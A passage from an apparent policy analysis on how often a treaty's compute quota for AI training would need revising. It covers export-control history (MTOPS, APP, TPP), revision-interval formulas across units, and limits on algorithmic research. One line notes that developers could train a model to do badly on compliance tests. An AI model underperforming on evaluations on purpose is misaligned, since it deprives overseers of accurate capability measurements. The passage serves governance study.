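The government's technical advisers considered several replacements. Counting processors would have spared regulators from revising the limit whenever chips got faster, but the industry couldn't agree on what counted as a processor. A measure based on electrical power failed because equally fast computers could have different ratings depending on their cases, power supplies and disk drives. Other experts proposed requiring licences for any computer fast enough to rank among the world's 500 fastest. That limit would rise automatically with each new generation of supercomputers, which suits a control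 meant to follow the market but makes it useless as a ceiling on capability.

If each data centre had its own limit and developers trained across several sites, inspectors would have to decide which sites to count as one, much as export officials had to decide when a group of computers counted as one machine.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006, the United States replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the Wassenaar members had agreed on the previous December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why. The old formula included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had become very good at because they handle sound and video, so it overstated these processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also underrated vector supercomputers, which apply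 one instruction to a whole row of numbers and which officials considered more important for national security.

APP counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, and weights them by the type of processor:

*APP = weight × peak 64-bit speed*

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The result is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The new limit was 0.75 WT, which a vector machine reached at 0.83 trillion operations per second and a machine built from ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion.

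This did not bring clusters back under control. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, says the 0.75 WT limit takes account of the Chinese clusters already on the list of the 500 fastest computers. Officials had stopped trying to control commodity clusters of that size and concentrated on specialised machines, which few companies could make.

Changing the unit also loosened the controls. Since 2002, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for the restricted countries, with extensive conditions. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of them would no longer need a licence. Officials could not show GAO how they had arrived at 0.75 WT. For several minor thresholds, the bureau took a chip that had just met the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. Parties that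 change a quota's unit should expect disputes over such conversions, since any rounding favours one side.

APP shows how a unit designed for one use can fail for another. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs 34 trillion ordinary 64-bit operations per second, so its APP is about 10 WT even with the lower weight. The B300 performs only about 1.3 trillion, or 0.4 WT, because Nvidia gave up 64-bit speed for faster low-precision arithmetic. The B300 would have been legal under the 2006 limit, although it trains AI models about two and a half times as fast as the H100.

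### Chip tests since 2022

When the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, the bureau used a different measure. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure later named TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-rate condition dealt with clusters by restricting the chips best suited to them, an idea that GAO's experts had discussed in 2000.

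The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by selling a chip that failed one. Nvidia's A100 met both, so in China Nvidia sold the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links.

In October 2023, the bureau dropped the condition on links. It required a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The bureau added the density test to stop companies from splitting a powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under the TPP limit. A lower band covered most data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, and less powerful ones if they were dense enough.

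| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China, 2022 test | Licence for China, 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 is just under the lower band. Its density is only about 2.9, because its circuits take up as much area as the H100's but are far slower. But it has the fast links and memory that help most in running finished models. In April 2025, the government required a licence for the H20 anyway. Nvidia said in a stock-market filing that the requirement covered chips with the H20's memory or link speed, so the bureau had returned to link speed, which it had removed from the test 18 months earlier.

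The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, is the closest the United States has come to a compute quota for other countries. Eighteen close allies could buy chips without a limit, while China and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. Most other countries each received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s (half of the example cluster) or fewer than 20,000 B300s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, about 1,700 H100s, did not count toward the allocation, and companies that met security standards could apply for separate allowances.

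Like any quota in TPP, the allocations would have lost meaning mainly through better algorithms, but they didn't last long enough for that to happen. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

Newer rules have again focused on individual chips and sites. In January 2026, the bureau began to review licences for chip sales to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its B200 does not. The rule also limits China's purchases of each chip to half of what American customers buy, measured in TPP, so the limit rises with American demand. According to UA.News, the planned rule for foreign data centres would set a threshold of 12 million TPP for each site rather than a total for each country.

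The new upper limit of 21,000 is 4.4 times the October 2022 limit of 4,800, an increase of about 1.6-fold a year. The comparison is rough because exporters of these chips still need a licence. But the increase is close to the growth in speed per chip, as one would expect of a limit that follows the market.

### Raising a limit and lowering one

The export record provides little evidence about whether governments could maintain a capability ceiling, because nearly all the changes to the MTOPS limits raised them, which is easier than lowering them. If officials did nothing, the limits covered more and more ordinary products, and companies that were losing sales pressed for a revision. A capability ceiling loosens if officials do nothing, so companies would have no reason to complain and would probably oppose the cut needed to maintain it.

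Raising an export limit also takes nothing away from anybody, whereas lowering a quota on chips or power would force owners to scrap, sell or switch off machines they had bought legally.

Delays would also have the opposite effect under a ceiling. The 180-day wait kept the notification threshold stricter than the government wanted. The same wait before a cut to a ceiling took effect would let effective compute grow 1.7-fold at *a* = 3. A wait of 14 months, the time between the Wassenaar agreement of 2009 and the President's report, would let it grow 3.6-fold, and even 60 days would allow a 20% increase.

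## How often each unit would have to be revised

Parties that want a quota to act as a ceiling have to keep lowering it, whatever its unit. How often they must do so depends partly on how much drift they will accept. Suppose they revise the quota whenever it permits *k* times the effective compute they first agreed on. The tolerance factor *k* might be 2 for cautious parties and 10 for relaxed ones.

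Without a quota, the largest training runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, effective compute at the frontier grew about 13.5-fold a year. At that rate, it doubled in about three months and grew tenfold in ten or eleven. The first version of Lennart Heim's *Training Compute Thresholds*, from April 2024, notes that a new generation of models generally needs about ten times the compute of the last one to be meaningfully better. Parties that choose *k* = 10 therefore accept roughly one new generation before they act.

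### The revision interval

The permitted effective compute grows by a factor of *h × a* each year, where *h* is the hardware gain that the unit lets through and *a* is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. It reaches *k* times its starting value after *T* years, when *(h × a)^T = k*. Taking logarithms gives the revision interval:

*T = ln k / (ln h + ln a)*

For a quota in money, with *h* = 1.49, *a* = 3 and *k* = 2, the formula gives 0.693 / (0.399 + 1.099), or 0.46 years. The table applies it to every unit, using the measured range of *h* where there is one.

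| Quota written in | *h* | *k* = 2, *a* = 1 | *k* = 2, *a* = 3 | *k* = 2, *a* = 10 | *k* = 10, *a* = 1 | *k* = 10, *a* = 3 | *k* = 10, *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP, or H100-equivalents | 1 | Never | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | Never | 25 months | 12 months |
| Power | 1.34–1.4 | 2.1–2.4 years | 5.8–6.0 months | 3.2 months | 6.8–7.9 years | 19–20 months | 10.5–10.6 months |
| Money | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 5.6 months | 3.1 months | 5.8 years | 18 months | 10.2 months |
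| Chips, by number | 1.36–1.6 | 1.5–2.3 years | 5.3–5.9 months | 3.0–3.2 months | 4.9–7.5 years | 18–20 months | 10.0–10.6 months |

If algorithms don't improve, a quota in FLOP never needs revising, while a quota in raw chip count may need revising after a year and a half. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the choice of unit makes much less difference. At *k* = 2, a quota in the best unit then lasts less than three weeks longer than one in the worst.

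This is because *ln h* and *ln a* are added in the denominator, and *ln h* never exceeds 0.47, so it makes little difference when *ln a* is large. Using FLOP instead of any other unit lengthens the interval by the fraction *ln h / ln a*. The next table shows this gain over money for *k* = 2, across the range from 2 to 50 that Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers 80% likely. It also includes the low estimate from small experiments.

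| *a* | FLOP | Money | Gain from choosing FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 17.7 months | 9.6 months | 85% |
| 2 | 12.0 months | 7.6 months | 58% |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 5.6 months | 36% |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 3.1 months | 17% |
| 50 | 2.1 months | 1.9 months | 10% |

Choosing FLOP gives the parties more than four extra months between revisions at the bottom of Ho's range and six days at the top. The published estimates that Ho collected for Epoch AI are even less certain, with error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. A FLOP quota would need its first revision after seven years at the low end and after six weeks at the high end.

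The tolerance factor *k* usually affects the time between revisions more than the choice of unit does. Raising *k* from 2 to 10 makes every interval 3.3 times as long, and choosing FLOP over money lengthens them as much only if algorithms improve by less than about 20% a year.

Parties can also create room by setting the initial limit well below the ceiling. If the aim were to allow nothing more capable than the example's run, the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would give a tolerance factor of 340. But that room starts to shrink as soon as the drafters pick the number, so part of it would be gone before the treaty took effect.

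### The example quota in every unit

The 100,000-chip example shows the same pattern. All four quotas start at 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute for a 100-day run. In the table, *a* is 3, and *h* is 1 for FLOP, 1.36 for chips, 1.4 for power and 1.49 for money. The parties base the quota on the newest chips and replace their chips as soon as better ones appear.

| Quota | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Limit that restores the start after 3 years |
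|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP per run | 1.0 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 9.2 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100,000 chips | 1.4 × 10^27 | 5.7 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^28 | 1,500 chips |
| 175 MW | 1.4 × 10^27 | 6.0 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 2.4 MW |
| $2.6 billion | 1.5 × 10^27 | 6.8 × 10^27 | 3.0 × 10^28 | $29 million |

A quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents would follow the FLOP row, and the parties would have to lower it to 3,700.

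After three years, the money quota permits 3.3 times as much effective compute as the FLOP quota. At *a* = 3, the FLOP quota reaches that level only 13 months later. Parties with a tolerance factor of 2 would revise the FLOP quota four times in those three years and the money quota six times. At *a* = 10, they would revise the FLOP quota nine times and the money quota eleven times.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If speed per chip grew 1.6-fold a year, the high case, the chip quota would permit 3.8 × 10^28 after three years, more than the money quota would. If a party replaced only a fifth of its chips each year, the table's figure for the chip quota would fall to 1.4 × 10^28. If a party kept every year's purchases, the figure for the money quota would rise to 7.4 × 10^28.

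### What the smooth formula hides

Hardware doesn't improve at a steady rate. By Epoch AI's figures, chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. An average rate works well over a longer period, but the revision intervals in question are all shorter than nine years. Over the nine years after the P100's launch in 2016, Nvidia's chips became about 37 times as cost-effective with the GB300, which is a factor of 1.49 a year, the same as the rate since 2023. With no algorithmic progress, the compute permitted by a money quota would double in 3.3 years at the 2024 rate and in 1.1 years at the 2025 rate. With *a* = 3, it would double in 6.4 and 4.8 months.

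A new chip generation can also use up most of the tolerance at once. When xAI moved from H100s to GB200s, its computing speed per watt rose 1.65-fold. Under a power quota with *k* = 2, that leaves a factor of 1.21 for everything else, and at *a* = 3 better algorithms would use up the remainder in about two months.

Algorithmic efficiency can also jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A jump of that size would exceed a tolerance of 2 as soon as developers adopted it and would use up most of a tolerance of 10. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about the steady trend, because with steady progress the parties would at least have warning that their limit was becoming unsafe.

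Even a steady trend shows up late. Nobody can measure an algorithmic gain until somebody has trained a model with it and somebody else has tested that model. The parties then have to agree on a cut and put it into force. If all this takes *D* years, and they begin only when the quota has reached the tolerance factor, then by the time of the cut it permits

*k × (h × a)^D*

times the original effective compute. For a FLOP quota with *k* = 2 and a delay of six months, that is 3.5 times the original at *a* = 3 and 6.3 times at *a* = 10. To stay within the tolerance, the parties have to begin *D* years early. If *D* is longer than the revision interval itself, they would have to begin before there was anything to measure. At *a* = 10 and *k* = 2, a six-month delay is already too long, since the whole interval is 3.6 months. Parties in that position can only cut on the basis of a forecast.

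Revisions may be needed sooner than forecast if AI systems take over AI research. Ho describes a possible feedback loop in which better models do more research and so produce better models. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much extra progress a given increase in research effort brings, and estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. If it did accelerate, *a* would rise over time and each revision interval would be shorter than the last. Ho also says it might not, because the big algorithmic gains may need large training runs, which a cap would forbid.

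### Cutting too late and cutting too far

If the ceiling exists to prevent a catastrophe, cutting it late is worse than cutting it early. Parties can reverse an early cut by raising the limit again, but a late cut can't undo a model that someone has already trained. Barnett rates the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

Cutting the limit early still has a drawback, since MIRI's staff concede that too low a limit would waste a huge amount of value. Repeated cuts would also reach a practical minimum. If the parties cut the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP by a factor of three every year, it would reach 10^22, the level meant to spare hobbyists, in a little over four years. If they cut it by a factor of ten every year, it would get there in two. Below that level, the ban would apply to ordinary people with ordinary equipment.

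Heim makes the more basic objection that algorithmic progress gives only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, and only if the aim is to hold capability constant. That may be the wrong aim, because society may learn to manage models of a given capability or find them less dangerous than feared. The threshold could then stay where it is or even rise. This argument is good when applied to a reporting threshold, but weaker for a treaty against superintelligence, because the parties would have to build such a system to learn whether they can manage it.

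How far to cut therefore depends on values as well as evidence. Ho's best guess for *a* is 10, with a one in ten chance that it is below 2 and a one in ten chance that it is above 50. Suppose harm grows in proportion to the logarithm of the error. A government that considers a quota too loose by some factor as bad as one too strict by the same factor would minimise expected harm by cutting tenfold a year, the median. If it considers looseness nine times as bad, it should cut fiftyfold, the 90th percentile. If it considers strictness nine times as bad, it should cut twofold, the 10th percentile, so two governments that accept all of Ho's evidence could propose cuts that differ by a factor of 25.

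### Ways to schedule revisions

*Fixed reviews* are the usual method in arms control. Scher and colleagues' draft calls for a review conference three years after the agreement takes effect and every three years after that. After three years, an unchanged FLOP limit would permit 27 times the original effective compute if *a* = 3 and 1,000 times if *a* = 10. Such conferences could settle broad questions but would be too infrequent to maintain a ceiling. The draft also requires each party to update its register of large chip clusters at least every 90 days, which is about how often a FLOP limit would need revising if *a* = 10.

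Fixed reviews have a further weakness. If the parties disagree, nothing happens and the ceiling loosens.

For *automatic reductions*, the treaty could state that the FLOP limit falls by a factor of three every year unless the parties agree otherwise. A government that wanted a looser ceiling would then have to persuade the others, whereas under fixed reviews that burden falls on the government that wants to keep the ceiling in place. With one cut a year, the permitted effective compute would still triple between cuts. A cut of about 9% every month has the same yearly effect and keeps the growth between cuts below 10%. Developers would need to know which limit applied to a run already under way, and the simplest choice is the limit in force when the run began.

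The trouble is that errors build up. If the schedule assumes one rate and the true rate is another, then after *t* years the quota is off by

*(true a / assumed a)^t*

A schedule that tightens the quota tenfold a year would leave it 25 times too loose after two years if the true rate were fiftyfold, and 25 times too strict if it were twofold. Someone has to check the schedule against real models often enough to catch such an error early.

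*New chips* are easy to use as a trigger, because manufacturers publish a chip's speed before they ship it in large numbers. The parties to a power or money quota could agree that each new chip lowers the limit in proportion to its gain per watt or per dollar. But they would first have to agree on how to compare chips, and then they could write the quota in H100-equivalents and skip the revisions. A trigger based on chips also doesn't account for *a*, the larger part of the erosion.

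*Test results* come closest to what the parties care about. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the coalition's technical body may require tests of any model from a declared training run, partly to find out whether the limits on FLOP, chips and research need to change. To turn a test into a revision, the testers could train models of several sizes with the methods in use when the agreement began, and estimate how much compute those methods would need to match the new model. If they would need more than *k* times the compute the new model took, the limit has to come down. The testers should include old models too, because a new way of prompting could make an existing model much better without any training, as Scher and colleagues point out.

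Tests come after training, however, and developers could train a model to do badly on them. Heim also worries that figures on effective compute reveal how good a company's algorithms are, and that publishing them could intensify the competition a treaty is meant to reduce. The draft partly addresses this by having the technical body run the tests at its own or other monitored sites and share only summaries, unless the director decides that the danger justifies sharing more.

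The most workable arrangement is probably an automatic cut that test results can speed up or slow down. The parties would then have a ceiling even in a year when they agreed on nothing, and they would not depend for long on a single guess about *a*.

### What a cut does to equipment

How often the parties can revise a quota also depends on what they lose with each cut. Suppose that *a* is 3 and that after one year they want to restore the example's original effective compute. If the quota is in FLOP, they lower the limit from 3.4 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^26, and nobody has to switch off a chip. The owner of the 100,000 H100s can't start another run as large as the last one, but can do more small runs or use the chips to serve customers with existing models.

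A quota in H100-equivalents would have to fall from 100,000 to about 33,000, idling 67,000 chips that cost $1.7 billion. A power quota would have to fall from 175 to 42 MW, so the owner would lose the use of about three quarters of the site's electricity, even after installing more efficient chips. Waiting for chips to wear out wouldn't help much, because an owner that retired a fifth of its chips each year and bought none would still have 80,000 after the first year.

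States have given up expensive equipment before. Scher and colleagues mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. But those treaties reduced arms to a fixed level, whereas a ceiling in chips or megawatts would require states to give up more equipment every few months. The US government might also have to pay for that equipment, since the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

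A FLOP cut costs little, but it leaves all the chips in place, so a party that left the agreement could immediately start a run far above the limit. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to develop superintelligence. They decided against this because existing AI models are useful and because they think inspectors can verify how the chips are used. Anyone who doubts that inspectors can do this has good reason to prefer cuts in chips, despite the cost.

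### Pairing two limits

Pairing a FLOP limit per run with a limit on chips in H100-equivalents avoids part of this dilemma. In both units *h* is 1, so better hardware doesn't weaken either limit. The parties can easily lower the FLOP limit every few months and leave the chip limit alone for years. The chip limit also constrains the number of runs, the use of finished models, and how fast a party could act if it broke the agreement, none of which a FLOP limit per run controls.

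The two limits can also correct for each other's counting rules. Under a chip limit based on TPP, a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gets nearly twice the training per day from the same chips. Scher and colleagues' draft counts a run's FLOP in 16-bit equivalents or as the plain number of operations, whichever is higher. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic therefore reaches the run limit sooner but can't do a larger run.

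Their definition of a small cluster also limits memory. A group of chips counts as small only if it has no more speed and no more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB in total. Six B300s would meet the speed limit, but each has 288 GB by Nvidia's specifications, so the memory limit allows only four. The memory limit also restricts how many AI agents a hidden cluster could run, which peak speed measures poorly.

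Pairing units does not slow *a*. If the parties lower only the FLOP limit, the chip limit still loses some of its meaning, because a party that decided to cheat could train a more dangerous model on the same chips each year. At *a* = 3, a 100-day run on the example's cluster would be worth 27 times as much after three years, whatever the official limit on runs was by then. The pair makes frequent revision practical, but it relies on inspectors to make sure the spare chips aren't used for forbidden runs.

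### Powers to amend a limit

The European Union's AI Act already provides for revising its 10^25 FLOP threshold. The European Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, according to the clause reproduced in the Commission's *Article 51*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty. The Commission makes these amendments through delegated acts, which are rules it issues under powers granted by the law. According to *EU AI Act*, an online copy of the law, this power lasts five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

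The clause doesn't specify which way the threshold should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and larger training runs are a reason to raise it. In a treaty meant to hold a ceiling, every party would have a legal argument for the change it already wanted. The clause also sets no timetable for revisions. At *a* = 3, a FLOP limit left unrevised for five years would permit 243 times the original effective compute.

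Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* is clearer about the direction of revision, and proposes an international agency that can lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. The agency would agree on its limits in discussion with the member states, and they would then have legal force in each state.

Scher and colleagues' draft contains the fastest revision procedure. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director of the technical body can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

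The thirty days are short enough even for rapid progress, since permitted effective compute grows by only about 21% in that time at *a* = 10. The veto is the larger problem. Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus makes the agreement resilient to pressure to relax its limits. Consensus does protect the number, but the effective compute that number permits grows without anyone's consent, and either government could block the cut needed to offset that growth. Keeping an emergency cut in force until both governments agreed to reverse it would fix much of this, because consensus would then also protect the limit on effective compute.

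### Holding the algorithmic rate down

Since *a* has the largest effect on every interval, slowing it is the most effective way to make revisions rarer. Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also lower *h* by restricting work on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways to make them. If all of this worked, both factors would fall to 1, and no quota in any unit would need revising once the parties had installed the best existing chips.

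Inspectors can enforce the approved list of methods more directly than any other part. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to show the technical body all of its code and training data, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve the run in writing. The list covers model designs, training algorithms, and ways of selecting and generating data, so it would also stop most gains from better data. It doesn't cover prompting or other methods that leave a finished model unchanged.

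Nobody monitors runs below 10^22 FLOP. A run just under that limit could match the largest legal run if it used a secret method a hundred times as efficient as the approved ones. If secret methods become three times as efficient each year, they would reach that level in a little over four years. If they become ten times as efficient each year, they would reach it in two.

Small experiments are enough to find many improvements. The thirtyfold gain in the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, took only eight H100s, half the number that the draft would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. Limits on hardware can't stop such work, so governments would have to watch the researchers. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because there are so few researchers. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that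 about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. They also think that most researchers want to obey the law, and that withdrawing funding and banning publication would have a large effect on their own.

Barnett, writing in August 2026, agrees that the small number of leading researchers is an advantage, since a government could hardly recruit many of them for a secret program unnoticed. He thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The formula's intervals of 3.6 to 7.6 months at *k* = 2 support this. But he also describes several ways the restrictions could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state that bars inspectors from its military data centres may also bar them from its classified research, and its rivals would then suspect a secret program even if there was none. Barnett lists the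 refusal of verification and the lack of credible enforcement as direct causes of failure.

He argues that the restrictions would also become far less effective once AI systems can do the research, because interviews and employment records apply only to people. That may happen soon, as MIRI notes that OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Governments relying on these restrictions would therefore have to start before such models were widely available, or monitor how they were used, which is much harder than monitoring training.

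Nobody has estimated how far restrictions would reduce *a*, but even partial success would help a great deal. If they reduced it from 3 to 1.2, the effective compute permitted under a FLOP quota would double in 3.8 years instead of seven and a half months. Under a money quota it would double in only 14 months, because most of the growth would then come from better hardware. The choice of unit would therefore start to matter if the restrictions worked, unless the limits on chip research worked too.

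They would probably work better for approved runs than for secret ones. Inspectors who see all the code can keep new methods out of a monitored data centre, so *a* could stay close to 1 there and the main FLOP limit might last for years. Secret research would continue at an unknown rate and mostly benefit parties that cheat. The limit on unmonitored chips would then need the most frequent revision. Scher and colleagues say their technical body might have to lower it from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. If secret methods improved threefold a year, that cut would offset seven and a half months of progress. It would also require inspectors to find clusters half as large as those they already expect to miss.
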